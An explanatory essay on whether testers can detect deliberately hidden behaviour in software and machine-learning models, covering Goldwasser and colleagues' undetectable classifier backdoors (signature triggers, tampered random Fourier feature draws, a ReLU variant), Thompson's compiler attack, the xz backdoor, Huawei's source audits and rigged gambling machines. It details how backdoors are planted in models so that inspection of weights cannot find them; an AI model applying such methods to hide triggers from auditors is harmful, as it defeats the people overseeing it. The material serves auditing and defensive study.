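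Goldwasser and colleagues prove this by showing that the first attacker can imitate the second. The first attacker generates a new pair of keys, puts the new verification key into a copy of the model, and then doctors practice inputs without the trainer's help. The first attacker could learn from these inputs whatever the second could learn from genuine doctored inputs, short of forging a signature.

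This limits an investigator who has only black-box access. If the bank catches one doctored application, it can resubmit it and show that the model approves it, but it can't use it to generate others or to estimate how many the company has sold. The dishonest company remains the only one able to produce doctored applications.

Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, built a version of the signature-based backdoor for image classifiers, with the message and signature hidden in the least significant bits of certain pixels. A separate verifier runs beside the classifier and overrides the classifier's answer when the signature is valid.

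### What a reader of the weights would find

In that design, a tester who inspects the system will see a component that checks signatures, which a picture classifier has no reason to contain. The trainer can make the check less conspicuous by building it into the network itself. Simple artificial neurons, which output 1 when a weighted sum of their inputs reaches a threshold, can compute the logical operations AND, OR and NOT. Any checking procedure can be built from these operations, so a neural network can verify a signature.

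But the network would still look odd, because it would contain an orderly block of logic, connected to a switch at the output, alongside the irregular weights that training produces. Ordinary training is most unlikely to produce such a block. Goldwasser and colleagues say that they did not try to hide the verifier and that someone with the model might discover it. A tester who finds it still can't trigger the backdoor, but can reject the model.

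They also sketch a verifier that has only four layers and uses sine functions. They think it would look more like a naturally trained network, but they could not prove it undetectable. Obfuscation, which scrambles a program while preserving what it does, doesn't guarantee undetectability either, since a scrambled program may not resemble anything that honest training produces. In 2022 they left open whether a backdoor in a natural training method could be both non-replicable and white-box undetectable.

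The signature theorem is therefore a strong argument against relying on black-box tests. It is also a fairly good argument for giving testers the weights, but the paper's other constructions undermine that conclusion.

### Hiding the backdoor in the random numbers

The main white-box construction concerns random Fourier features, a method that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007. It suits the purpose because most of the numbers in the finished model are random draws that training never changes. An honest trainer proceeds as follows:

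1. Draw a random vector g, which has one number for each entry of the input. Each number comes from a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Also draw a random offset b between 0 and 1.
2. Define a feature φ(x) = cos(2π(g·x + b)). Here g·x means multiplying each entry of the input by the matching entry of g and adding up the results.
3. Repeat this with fresh draws until there are m features.
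4. Use the training data to choose a weight wᵢ for each feature, and classify an input by whether w₁φ₁(x) + … + wₘφₘ(x) is positive or negative.

Each feature is a wave that rises and falls as the input moves in the direction of g. A weighted sum of enough waves can trace a complicated boundary between approvals and rejections, though no single wave is informative.

The dishonest trainer changes only how g is drawn. The trainer picks a secret key s, a vector whose entries are mostly zero, and then draws each g from a distribution in which g·s is almost exactly a half-integer, such as −1.5, 0.5 or 2.5. The trainer handles the training data, the formula for the features and the choice of weights honestly.

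To activate the backdoor, the keyholder adds s to the input, which raises g·x + b by g·s in each feature. Because g·s is a half-integer, the cosine moves by a whole number of cycles plus half a cycle, which reverses its sign. For example, suppose that g·x + b = 0.1, so the feature equals cos(0.2π), or about 0.81. If g·s = 2.5, the new total is 2.6 and the feature equals cos(5.2π), or about −0.81. Every feature changes sign in this way while the weights stay the same, so the whole sum changes sign and the model approves an application it had rejected.

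As Collins and colleagues point out, this model has no conditional step that checks for a trigger and that an auditor could identify as evidence, because doctored inputs go through the same arithmetic as all others. A tester can only examine the vectors g and try to judge whether they are really random.

### Why the tampered draws look honest

For an input with 10,000 entries, one version of the construction uses a key s that changes 100 of them and has a length of 20 (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Those 100 entries of each g define a point in 100-dimensional space. Honest draws form a round cloud of points, while tampered draws form a cloud cut into thin parallel layers at right angles to s, which is why researchers call such distributions "Gaussian pancakes".

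The layers are only 1/20 of a standard deviation apart, so even along the secret direction s, the cloud has practically the same average and spread as an honestly generated one. In every direction at right angles to s, the cloud is perfectly ordinary. Common detectors look for a direction with unusual spread, so they would find nothing.

A tester who looked along exactly the right direction would see the layers. But an error of three degrees would blur them together completely, and in 100 dimensions fewer than one in 10¹²⁰ random directions falls within three degrees of the right one. Guessing the direction is therefore impractical for the same reason as guessing the betting sequence in the slot machine example.

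This shows only that guessing the direction fails. A better method might calculate it from the vectors. To rule that out, Goldwasser and colleagues connect the backdoor to Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE), a problem that Joan Bruna, Oded Regev and colleagues introduced in 2021.

In CLWE, a solver receives many pairs (y, z), where y is a random bell-curve vector and z is a number between 0 and 1. There are two possibilities:

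- z is random and has nothing to do with y.
- z is the fractional part of γ(y·u) + noise, where u is a secret direction and γ is a known scale.

The solver must decide which kind of pairs these are. If z kept its whole-number part, the solver could estimate u from enough pairs by ordinary linear algebra. Discarding that part removes the linear relationship between y and z, and the noise blocks methods that depend on exact equations.

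Now suppose that a tester has an efficient way to recognize backdoored models. Someone could use it to solve CLWE:

1. Keep only the pairs in which z is very close to ½, and discard the z's. If z was random, the remaining vectors are ordinary bell-curve draws. If not, they are the vectors for which γ(y·u) is close to a half-integer, which makes them pancake draws.
2. Scatter the entries of each vector over random positions in a longer vector, using the same positions each time, and fill the gaps with fresh random numbers. This hides the layers among entries that carry no signal.
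3. Use these vectors as the g's, and train a random Fourier features model on them in the usual way.
4. Give the model to the tester. A verdict of "backdoored" means that the pairs had the secret structure.

Every step is fast, so an efficient detector would give an efficient solution to CLWE. Bruna and colleagues had already proved that such a solution would give an efficient quantum algorithm for old lattice problems.

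A lattice is the regular grid of points reached by adding whole-number multiples of some starting vectors. Finding the shortest step from one grid point to another is easy in two dimensions, but in hundreds of dimensions, with badly chosen starting vectors, nobody knows an efficient way to find even a step close to the shortest. The proof uses two versions of this problem: deciding whether the shortest step is below a given length or exceeds it by a large factor, and finding a full set of independent steps that are all nearly as short as possible.

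The theorem's main assumption is that at least one of these two problems has no efficient quantum algorithm that works on every lattice. Cryptographers call this a worst-case assumption, and it is comparatively safe. Even a detector that worked only on typical backdoored models would yield an algorithm that works on every lattice, including the hardest.

Under this assumption, the theorem shows that *no feasible algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honest random Fourier features model with more than a negligible advantage*, even if it has all the weights, the training data and the random draws. It also shows that adding the key to an input reverses the model's answer. For an input with d entries and any constant c that the trainer chooses, the key changes at most d^(1/c) entries and has length 2d^(1/(2c)). In the example above, d = 10,000 and c = 2, so the key changes at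 most 100 entries and has length 20. By comparison, some earlier theory predicts natural adversarial examples at a distance of around √d, which here is 100.

The second conclusion also assumes that the honest weighted sum is never too close to zero. The values of g·s are only approximately half-integers, so each feature's reversal is slightly off, and for an input near the boundary these errors could add up to more than the sum itself. Collins and colleagues ran into this problem in one model with 1,200 features, where the real key reversed 86.9% of the answers, compared with 48.9% for a random fake key. When they brought g·s closer to half-integers, the real key's rate rose to at least 99.8%. The backdoored model with the lower reversal rate had an accuracy of 68.8%, compared with 68.4% for a clean model.

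### What the white-box result costs a cheat, and a tester

This backdoor is easy to copy because the doctored input is always the original plus s. Anyone who sees an application before and after doctoring can subtract one from the other to recover the key s, then use it on any other application. Collins and colleagues add that a bank that keeps its records might notice the same offset recurring in otherwise unrelated inputs. That would expose the use of the backdoor without contradicting the theorem, which concerns only the model. A cheat could reduce this risk by using the key rarely, or only once.

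The result rules out some tests that certify robustness, as well as searches for backdoors. Suppose a training method produces classifiers with no adversarial examples, and a laboratory has an efficient procedure for certifying this. If the method allows an undetectable backdoor, there is another classifier in which every input has an adversarial example, and the procedure can't reliably distinguish the two. It must therefore either sometimes certify the backdoored classifier or almost always fail to certify the robust one. Goldwasser and colleagues regard this as a serious obstacle to any certificate of robustness.

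It also limits what a tester gains by confirming that the trainer ran the right program on the right data. The confirmation has to cover the random numbers too, for example by having someone else supply them. Cryptographers had learned a similar lesson from Dual EC DRBG, a random number generator in a NIST standard that turned out to allow a backdoor.

### A second construction, with ReLU neurons

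Goldwasser and colleagues outline another backdoor, for a one-layer network of ReLU neurons, to show that the hiding method does not depend on cosines. ReLU neurons are common in modern models. A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The honest trainer draws vectors g₁ to gₘ at random from a bell-curve distribution. For an input x, the network outputs +1 if the average of the values max(0, gᵢ·x) exceeds a threshold, which the trainer sets using the data.

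The dishonest trainer again changes only the random draws, this time by slightly stretching the distribution of the vectors gᵢ along a secret direction s, a vector of length 1 with few nonzero entries. Adding a multiple of s to an input x makes the values gᵢ·x vary more widely. Since the ReLU cuts off the negative values and keeps the positive ones, wider variation raises the average and pushes it over the threshold. The backdoor can only change an output from −1 to +1.

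Finding such a stretch is called sparse principal component analysis. With unlimited computing power, a tester could try every small set of entries and look for extra spread, but for suitable sizes, an efficient method would contradict a conjecture about planted cliques. In a network of 10,000 people where a coin toss decides whether each pair are friends, the largest group of mutual friends would normally have about 20 members. If someone secretly made 50 people all friends with each other, that group would be a planted clique. An exhaustive search would reveal it, but nobody knows an efficient method that reliably finds a hidden group much smaller than the square root of the network's size, here 100.

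Formally, if no efficient algorithm can detect planted cliques of that size, then the stretched draws give a white-box undetectable, one-way backdoor for this training method. This result holds for inputs of length 1, provided that the number of entries the key changes grows more slowly than √d.

This result is weaker than the one for random Fourier features. The proof is only a sketch, and part of the trigger's effect comes from making the input larger, which would raise the average in an honest network too. For an input of length 1 that doesn't overlap with s, the average starts at about 0.40. If the stretch doubles the variance along s and the keyholder adds 2s, the average rises to about 1.20 in the tampered network, compared with about 0.89 in an honest one. The planted clique assumption is also easier to break than the lattice one. Known algorithms solve planted clique in roughly n^(log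 n) steps, which is slower than any fixed power of n but far faster than exponential.

### How secure the assumptions are

All these proofs are conditional, and AI systems made several discoveries in late 2026 that bear on the conditions. The most relevant is Anthropic's quantum attack on lattice problems. According to a panel of cryptographers, the attack takes about n^(log n) steps on certain structured lattices (CIRG, *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, 2026). Structured lattices have special algebraic properties that make cryptography more efficient, which generic lattices lack (Ryan, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, 2026).

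The random Fourier features backdoor doesn't depend on the structure this attack exploits. Its proof requires only that some lattices be hard, so it holds even if a structured family proves easier than expected. Anthropic reported no better attack on unstructured lattices, and CIRG thinks some of its other findings strengthen the theoretical basis for cryptography that uses them. Collins and colleagues also cite later research that bases the hardness of CLWE on an older, better-studied problem, Learning With Errors, using an argument that doesn't need a quantum computer. The assumption behind the white-box theorem therefore looks at least as solid as it did in 2022.

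Like most results in cryptography, though, these theorems concern what happens as n grows. They don't establish that a backdoor in a model of any particular size is safe from detection. A key that changes fewer of an input's entries is less conspicuous, but it also leaves the tester an easier lattice problem, with fewer dimensions. With 10,000 entries and c = 4, for instance, the secret direction lies in 10 dimensions.

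OpenAI's disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 has less effect. The hypothesis was a conjecture about how slow every algorithm for certain logic problems must be, and none of the backdoor proofs assume it. CIRG mentions slightly faster attacks on structured lattices that follow from the disproof. But the disproof doesn't establish that P equals NP, as Popular AI (2026) notes in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*

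If P equals NP, every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, at least in the sense that the time needed grows as some fixed power of the problem's size. Signatures would then be easy to forge, because a valid signature is easy to check, and the lattice and clique assumptions would also fail. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported talk of this kind in late November, but rumors don't give us reason to expect the backdoors to become detectable.

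Regulators would have little reason to welcome P being equal to NP, because the hash comparisons that Nevada's inspectors use also depend on certain problems being infeasible to solve. If the algorithms for solving those problems were fast in practice, a dishonest manufacturer could construct a rigged program with the same hash as an approved one, whichever hash function the regulator chose.

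## The case for checking how software was built

Searching a finished program for hidden behavior is open-ended. The tester has to recognize something its maker has disguised, and a tester who finds nothing may just have looked in the wrong place. Checking how the program was built is a narrower task. The tester can compile the source code with the same tools and see whether the result matches the program exactly, without knowing what a backdoor would look like.

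Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, gave a stronger argument for checking how software was built rather than the finished product. He showed that someone can read all of a program's source code, compile it themselves, and still end up with a backdoor.

### Thompson's compiler

Many compilers are written in the language they translate, so programmers use the existing copy of a compiler to compile its next version. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, exploited this to plant a backdoor in the Unix login program, which checks passwords. The attack goes as follows:

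1. Add a routine to the compiler's source code that recognizes the login program. Whenever the compiler translates that program, the routine makes it accept a secret password as well as the real one.
2. Add a second routine that recognizes the source code of the compiler itself and inserts both routines into the translation. To do this, it has to reproduce its own text, including the part that does the reproducing. This sounds impossible, but programmers had long written self-reproducing programs as a puzzle.
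3. Compile the altered source with the ordinary compiler, and install the result as the official compiler.
4. Delete both routines from the source code.

The source code of both the login program and the compiler is now clean. An administrator who reads and recompiles both will still get a login program that accepts the secret password, because the installed compiler puts the routines into every new compiler it builds. Thompson concluded that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself". He added that he could have attacked other programs that handle programs, or the microcode inside a processor, where a backdoor would be almost impossible to detect.

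The attack takes only 99 lines of code and a 20-line script. Cox got the original code from Thompson and ran it on a simulated 1970s Unix system (*Running the "Reflections on Trusting Trust" Compiler*, 2023). The clean compiler was 10,724 bytes long and the tampered one was 12,918. When Cox used the tampered compiler to compile the clean source, it produced another 12,918-byte compiler. To avoid detection by testers, the attack code did nothing when a user asked the compiler to print its intermediate text.

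Thompson let a group of colleagues copy the tampered compiler. According to Cox, they noticed something was wrong because a bug made the compiler grow each time it compiled itself, and they eventually broke its ability to reproduce. A more careful attacker would have avoided that bug.

Few attackers need anything so elaborate because, as Cox points out, almost nobody checks whether the programs they run match the published source. But attackers do target build tools. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* describes XcodeGhost, a 2015 attack in which app developers used a counterfeit copy of Apple's programming tools. The counterfeit added malicious code to more than 4,000 iPhone apps, which reached Apple's App Store. The developers were honest, and reading their source code would not have revealed the malicious code.

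### Compiling twice

For about twenty years, many security specialists thought Thompson's attack was undetectable. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a way to detect it from a short suggestion by Henry Spencer. The tester needs the suspect compiler, A, its source code, and a second compiler, T, from somewhere else. In the simplest case, where A is said to have compiled itself, the tester computes

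stage 1 = compile(source of A, using T)
stage 2 = compile(source of A, using stage 1)

and checks whether stage 2 is identical to A, bit for bit.

Stage 1 will not be identical to A, because different compilers translate the same source differently, and T might even produce instructions for another kind of processor. But if T has translated faithfully, stage 1 behaves as A's source prescribes, so it translates any program exactly as a clean A would. Stage 2 is therefore what a clean A would produce from its own source, which is what A is claimed to be. If A contains Thompson's routines, stage 2 will lack them and the two files will differ. In Cox's case, the files would be 10,724 and 12,918 bytes.

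Wheeler gives a formal proof that a match means the source and the compiled program correspond, and tried the method on four compilers. One was GCC, which is very widely used, and another was a small compiler containing a deliberate attack. The proof depends on several assumptions:

- T and the machines involved must contain nothing that affects this particular job. T can be slow, and it can even be malicious in other ways.
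- T must handle the programming language in the way A's source requires.
- The compiler that A's source describes must be deterministic, which means that it always gives the same output for the same input.
- The tester must obtain the true files and compare them honestly. A rigged operating system could run one copy of A and show the tester another. Wheeler's remedy is to shut the machine down and read its storage directly.

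The tester doesn't have to know which of the two compilers is clean. As Cox explains, a match means that both are clean or that both contain the same backdoor. To pass the test, an attacker must therefore have put the same backdoor in T beforehand, while the tester can choose T at the last moment, use several, or write one in private. This advantage for the defender is unusual in computer security, where an attacker normally needs to find only one weak point and the defender has to protect them all.

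Another approach is to avoid having a compiler compile itself. Anyone can rebuild the compiler for the Go language by starting with version 1.4, which is written in a different language, and using each version to compile the next. Helsing's *Trusting trust* describes building a whole set of tools from a 256-byte program, which is short enough to check by hand.

None of this protects against a tampered processor. Wheeler thinks the double-compiling method could work for chips in principle, but it is hard to show that two chips are identical, and contracts often forbid chip designers from seeing the full details of components they buy from other companies.

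### Builds that anyone can repeat

All these comparisons need reproducible builds, in which the same source gives the same program every time. In practice, the program can vary because compilers and packaging tools pick up information from their surroundings. Cox's first two tampered compilers differed in six bytes only because the compiler had copied the source file's name into the program, and one file was called "ccevil.c" and the other "cc.c".

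A common cause of differences between builds is the date and time that some compilers write into their output. The usual solution is to give every tool the same fixed date, such as the date of the last change to the source. File order can also matter, because a tool that packs files in the order the disk lists them may produce different packages on two computers. The build therefore has to sort the files first. A newer compiler may translate the same line into faster instructions, so the developer has to record the exact version of every tool and library, and rebuilders have to use those versions. User names, folder names and random numbers can also cause differences.

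These details matter to someone looking for deceit because a developer can hide a harmful difference among harmless ones. If two builds normally differ in 3,000 places, a tester will be tempted to accept the 3,001st difference without checking it.

After one successful rebuild, the tester still relies on the person who did it, who might be dishonest or using the same corrupted compiler as the developer. Several independent rebuilders are better. Suppose each of three rebuilders has a 5% chance of being under an attacker's control. If these chances are independent, the chance that the attacker controls all three is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. But if all three use the same compiler, and it has a 1% chance of containing a backdoor, the chance that all of them are wrong is at least 1 in 100, and adding more rebuilders who use that compiler won't bring it below that.

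The GNU Mes project, which makes a small compiler for rebuilding other software, shows how hard it is to make test builds independent of each other. Its developers rebuilt the compiler on three versions of Linux with three major versions of GCC, and got identical files each time. Wheeler welcomes this as a real use of double-compiling but says it increases confidence only to a limited extent, because the three systems share many components and all used GCC to compile.

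Public rebuilding also requires public source code and access to the program that customers receive. Telegram, for example, publishes the source code of its iPhone app, but Apple encrypts apps before delivering them. According to Wheeler, outsiders can access the delivered program only on a phone whose restrictions someone has removed. If the source code is secret, as with a slot machine, a regulator could at least have two laboratories compile it separately.

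### Signed records of a build

Most software customers can't rebuild the programs they use, so the industry has developed records that they can check instead. SLSA grades a program's provenance by how hard it would be to fake. At the first build level, the developer supplies a record of how it built the program. At the second, a hosted build service creates and signs the record. At the third, the service also prevents builds from interfering with each other and keeps its signing key out of reach of each developer's build instructions.

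The third level makes it much harder for an insider to swap the program after the build or to build it from secretly altered source. The record's value against a dishonest developer depends on who runs the service. If the developer runs it, the party under suspicion signs the record. If another company runs it, the developer would have to corrupt that company or put the hidden behavior in the source code.

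Sigstore, an open-source signing project, adds a public log of signatures that outsiders can search. A developer who sends one customer an altered version must either record its signature in the log or deliver a program that is missing from it. As with hashes, somebody has to check the log to catch this.

### The xz backdoor

In March 2024, Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered a backdoor in xz Utils, a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems. Someone using the name Jia Tan had contributed to the project for more than two years, become one of its maintainers, and then released versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 with the backdoor inside. On some Linux systems, the program that handles remote logins loads the xz library, and the backdoor made those machines run commands signed with a secret key. As in Goldwasser and colleagues' construction, a tester without the key could not have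 found the backdoor by trying inputs.

Jia Tan split the backdoor in two. The main part sat in the project's public repository, disguised as compressed test files. The script that started unpacking it and adding it to the library was only in the release package, an archive of source code that Jia Tan prepared by hand. Many Linux distributions, the organizations that compile and package software for users, built xz from this archive. Anyone who compiled the public repository instead got a clean library. The script also acted only during certain kinds of build, such as builds of official Debian packages.

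Several of the controls above would have missed this backdoor. The signature on the release package was valid because Jia Tan was entitled to sign it. Independent rebuilders who started from that package would all have produced the same backdoored library, and their matching results would have been falsely reassuring. Double-compiling would also have found nothing wrong, since the compilers had not been tampered with.

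Comparing the release package with the repository would have exposed the extra script. However, such packages normally contain some files that the repository lacks, which developers generate with standard tools just before a release. A tester would have had to regenerate those files and ask about every remaining difference. Distributions could also have stopped the attack, in the form it took, by building directly from the repository or by accepting only packages that a hosted service had made from it, with provenance to prove it.

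Jia Tan could have responded by putting the script in the repository, where more people would have had a chance to see it. But xz had very few active developers, and a required second reviewer might not have questioned test files that were meant to look corrupt.

None of these controls caught the backdoor. Freund noticed that logins were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than before, and he traced the delay to xz. He found the backdoor by observing how the software ran, which weakens the case for having testers concentrate on how software was built. But he was investigating something else at the time, and a faster backdoor might have stayed hidden for years.

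### Huawei's source code in Banbury

A dishonest developer can refuse to publish its source code but still show it to selected testers. The fullest trial of this arrangement took place in Banbury, England, where the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in November 2010. It examined the equipment that Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer, supplied to British telephone and broadband networks.

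Huawei owned the centre, but the British government controlled much of its work. Permanent staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, approved the list of products to examine. The accounting firm Ernst & Young checked every year that Huawei's headquarters was not interfering. An oversight board, chaired by the head of the NCSC, with a Huawei executive as deputy, reported to the government.

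The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016) concluded that the centre had provided assurance that any risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated". Two years later, the board's *2017 Annual Report* offered "only limited assurance".

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) repeated that verdict and gave detailed reasons. The centre had 38 staff. In 2018 it completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to network operators. Many of these were basic programming errors, and some had survived from earlier versions. The board also could not be confident that the source code the centre had examined was the code running in British networks.

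To settle that, the centre had been trying to establish "binary equivalence", meaning that Huawei's source, when compiled in Banbury, produced a program equivalent to the one Huawei released. The two programs could differ as long as the testers could explain the differences. By early 2019 they had succeeded with one product, a piece of broadband equipment, but no British operator could use that version. Work on three other products was unfinished.

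The obstacle was disorder in Huawei's build process. Huawei compiled its software on virtual machines that contained leftovers from earlier builds. Some of its tools were long out of date and gave results that varied between runs or with the computer's settings. Components with the same version number contained different code. The HCSEC Oversight Board doubted that the project was worth continuing until Huawei had redesigned the whole process. The centre had described many of these problems in 2016, and Huawei had rejected its findings.

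The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* said that the centre had now verified equivalence for eight product builds, and that Huawei had promised to provide it for all officially released versions of its network products sold in Britain from December 2020. But the assurance remained limited, and the NCSC was not confident that this progress would last, because each match was still a special project rather than a normal result of Huawei's process.

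The same report explained why the centre's first attempt at matching had failed in 2011. A team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending it only the source code for the features that British operators had bought. In December 2016 Huawei committed to supplying everything, and the full code appears to have arrived from 2017. So the reassuring conclusion for 2015–16 came when the testers probably did not have all the source. This is a good reason to insist on a rebuild, because someone who only reads source code may not notice that part of it is missing, but a program won't compile properly without it.

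The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) said eight product builds had met the standard during 2020, as expected, and repeated Huawei's promise for the rest. It no longer gave a verdict of "limited assurance", and the NCSC expected to offer better assurance once a new telecommunications security law was in force. Yet the report found no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software. American sanctions had also forced Huawei to replace components. The NCSC feared it would be unable to give sufficient assurance about some products as a result, and advised operators to stop buying them.

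The NCSC did not think that interference by the Chinese state caused the defects in Huawei's products, so the case is mainly evidence of how hard it is to examine a badly organized developer. But a dishonest developer could use the same disorder to hide deliberate flaws. Testers who find hundreds of accidental vulnerabilities have little chance of recognizing one that was planted deliberately, and when no two builds match, they can't treat a mismatch as a warning.

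### When the source itself is dishonest

A reproducible build establishes that a program matches its source code, but the source code could still contain deliberately concealed behavior. The HCSEC Oversight Board likewise noted of its own project that a link between source and program is not evidence of the program's quality or security.

As with slot machines, a match means a dishonest developer has to hide the behavior from whoever reads the source. Programmers have shown that this is possible in contests, such as the Underhanded C Contest, for code that looks innocent but does something malicious. Wheeler notes that many of the published tricks have simple remedies. Some rely on misleading layout, which a tester can remove by reformatting the code automatically. Others rely on well-known mistakes, such as typing "=" for "==", which a tool can highlight.

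Wheeler also suggests that testers develop some of their search tools privately and never release them. A developer can run every public tool on its own code before submitting it and revise the hidden part until none of them flags it, but it can't do this with a tool it has never seen.

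## What past frauds show about certification

The fairest way to judge certification's record is to look at people who set out to beat it. Three of the best-documented cases come from gambling, and a fourth from the car industry.

### American Coin

American Coin supplied video poker and keno machines to bars and cocktail lounges around Las Vegas. From 1983 a state license also let its owners build and alter machines, so the same people could program a machine, install it and collect the money. Burbank's *License To Steal* reports that Larry Volk, a former programmer at the company, admitted to Gaming Control Board agents that he had written programs that withheld some jackpots when players bet the maximum number of coins. The company had put these programs in at least 500 of its 1,106 machines. Volk said two owners had ordered this and that he feared losing his job if he refused. The Board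 estimated that the programs kept $10 million to $20 million from players between 1986 and 1989.

The number of rigged machines is uncertain. The Las Vegas Sun's *Accomplice in slaying of slot programmer gets 10 years* reports an allegation that 300 were rigged. The paper's earlier *Man wanted in murder of slot tech arrested in Ariz* gives a figure of more than 1,100, which looks like the company's whole stock.

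Playing the machines would have been a slow way to catch this. A video poker player gets a royal flush, the top hand, about once in 40,000 hands. An honest machine has a 99% chance of producing at least one in about 184,000 hands, which would take a tester about 300 hours to play at ten hands a minute.

The accounts could have exposed the fraud sooner. On a common prize table, royal flushes return about 2% of the money bet at the maximum stake. If half the machines never paid them, the payout rate across all the company's machines would be about one percentage point too low. Over ten million games, chance would typically move that rate by only about 0.16 points. But American Coin kept the records itself and did not keep them very well. In 1983 the Board learned that the owners were paying themselves from the machines' cash before banking the rest. It still recommended the new license, on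 condition that the company pay salaries by check.

Checking the chips would have been quicker still, because American Coin had installed chips that the state had never approved. Bourie (1997), in an article reposted as *Steve Will Do It Gambling*, describes how Nevada's inspectors did this in the 1990s. They took the chips out of a machine, put them into a laptop, and compared their hashes with a database of approved ones. They aimed to visit every location about once every two years, and at a bar with 15 machines or fewer they checked every machine.

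American Coin had machines in 93 locations, about 12 in each. At the rate Bourie describes, inspectors would have reached nearly one of these locations a week and found a rigged chip on most visits. The scheme would have lasted a few weeks, but it lasted more than three years, so the Board was presumably checking much less often, or less thoroughly, in the late 1980s.

Accounts differ on what exposed the company. The Las Vegas Sun credits Volk's disclosure. According to Bourie, the Board seized about 1,000 machines in July 1989 after discovering unapproved chips, and Burbank dates Volk's admission to about September. That order suggests inspectors found the chips and Volk then explained them, though someone may have tipped off the inspectors.

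The owners lost their licenses and paid $1 million in fines, at most a tenth of what the Board thought the programs had withheld. The company went bankrupt. A hired gunman killed Volk in October 1990, and prosecutors dropped the criminal case because they didn't think they could prove it without him. A federal judge later accepted the third owner's claim that he had known nothing of the scheme. The threat of losing a license, one of the main arguments for Nevada's system, did not stop this company.

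### Ronald Harris

The American Coin case showed that inspectors needed to check machines in the field. Ronald Harris used those checks to rig machines. His program spread through the laptops that the Board's agents connected to slot machines, so more inspections would have led to more rigged machines.

A second inspector with separately programmed equipment could have caught this by comparing hashes of a machine's software from before and after a colleague connected the official laptop. The Board was unlikely to run such a check on Harris because it was guarding against casinos and manufacturers, and he was its employee.

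Harris's second scheme involved no tampering that an inspector could find. By late 1994 he had a program that predicted the results of some poker and keno machines without altering them, the Las Vegas Sun reported. That December, he and an accomplice, Reid McNeal, won $10,000 from a Las Vegas keno machine in under five minutes. The hash of every program on that machine could have matched the approved list. The remedy was a generator whose next number nobody can calculate, which Nevada will require from 2027.

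Police arrested McNeal after he won a $100,000 keno payout in Atlantic City, before the casino paid him. They arrested Harris when he landed back in Las Vegas. A Las Vegas Sun chronology puts Harris's arrest in January 1995, and the Board did not send the attorney general details of the slot scheme until October. The Board seems to have uncovered the rigged slot machines only because Harris went after a large keno payout.

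Prosecutors used the tax forms of Harris and three companions to identify at least $42,000 in illegal jackpots. That figure excludes any winnings that never appeared on a tax form, and the prosecutor said nobody knew the real total.

### Eddie Tipton

The Multi-State Lottery Association, based in Iowa, builds computers that draw winning numbers for state lotteries. Eddie Tipton wrote the software for the ones in Wisconsin and later became the association's security director. The Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2016) explains how he made some of the drawings predictable.

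The normal software produced random numbers. Tipton's version of one file diverted the program to a different routine when three conditions held:

- It was the 147th, 327th or 363rd day of the year, which in most years means May 27, November 23 or December 29.
- It was a Wednesday or a Saturday, the days on which Wisconsin drew its Megabucks lottery.
- It was after 8 p.m.

The routine then calculated two seeds, or starting values, from facts such as the machine's name, how many numbers the game drew and the range they came from. It fed the seeds into a formula that gave the winning numbers. Anyone who knew the formula and all these facts could do the same calculation in advance.

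Wisconsin held 314 regular Megabucks drawings between December 29, 2007 and December 29, 2010, and only four met the conditions. On other days the file did not affect the generator, so a laboratory collecting millions of numbers would have been testing normal output. Even a test on one of the four evenings might have missed the fraud if it only checked whether each number came up equally often, because predictable numbers can still be evenly spread.

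A tester who suspected that the trigger depended on the date could have found it quite easily, unlike a trigger that requires a digital signature. There are only 14 possible calendars, because a year can start on any of seven weekdays and may or may not be a leap year. The tester could have set the machine's clock to each of the roughly 5,100 evenings in those calendars and run the same drawing twice from the same starting conditions. On the affected evenings, Tipton's routine would probably have given the same six numbers both times, which an unaltered generator would almost never do.

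Investigators did something similar years later. According to the Portland Press Herald, the association's other suspect generators had been erased or destroyed, but Wisconsin had kept its three machines in locked storage after retiring them in 2013. State agents took them in September 2015. Herb Delahanty, a consultant working with the security company SeNet, compared the suspicious file with the version the association had submitted for outside verification and found that they differed. He then recreated the conditions of the four drawings on the original machines and got exactly the winning numbers. Megabucks has about 14 million possible results, so the odds of matching all four by luck are about 1 in 4 × 10²⁸.

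At first, prosecutors suspected that Tipton used a USB stick in 2010 to install a rootkit, a program that hides itself from a computer's owner. The Associated Press' *How lottery insider allegedly fixed jackpots* (2015) reported that nobody found a trace of the rootkit. A jury convicted him in 2015 anyway. If Wisconsin had wiped its machines, as other lotteries did, investigators might never have learned how the numbers became predictable.

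Accounts differ on how the altered file got past the outside auditor. According to court documents described in NBC Chicago's *Lottery Insider's Brother Arrested in Jackpot-Fixing Scandal*, someone installed it after a security firm had verified the software. Robert Rhodes, a friend of Tipton's who claimed one of the prizes, told investigators that Tipton said he had compiled the code on camera while the auditor watched online, and had slipped in his own file with the same size and checksum as the real one.

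A checksum is a simpler fingerprint than a cryptographic hash, designed to catch accidental errors. A 32-bit checksum has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so a computer can keep adjusting a few spare bytes in an altered file until its checksum matches the original's. Rhodes's story is secondhand, but if it is true, Tipton defeated a witnessed build of the kind GLI accepts from slot machine manufacturers.

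The same control would have worked in either case. Someone other than Tipton should have compiled the code, recorded a strong hash, and compared it with the file on the Wisconsin machines after every update. A Wisconsin official recalled that Tipton helped update the software in late 2007, shortly before the first rigged drawing there.

Schneier (2016), in *Hacking Lottery Machines*, understood the news reports to mean that the software gave predictable results only after the audit. The complaint suggests a simpler explanation, in which the auditor approved a clean file and Tipton used a different one.

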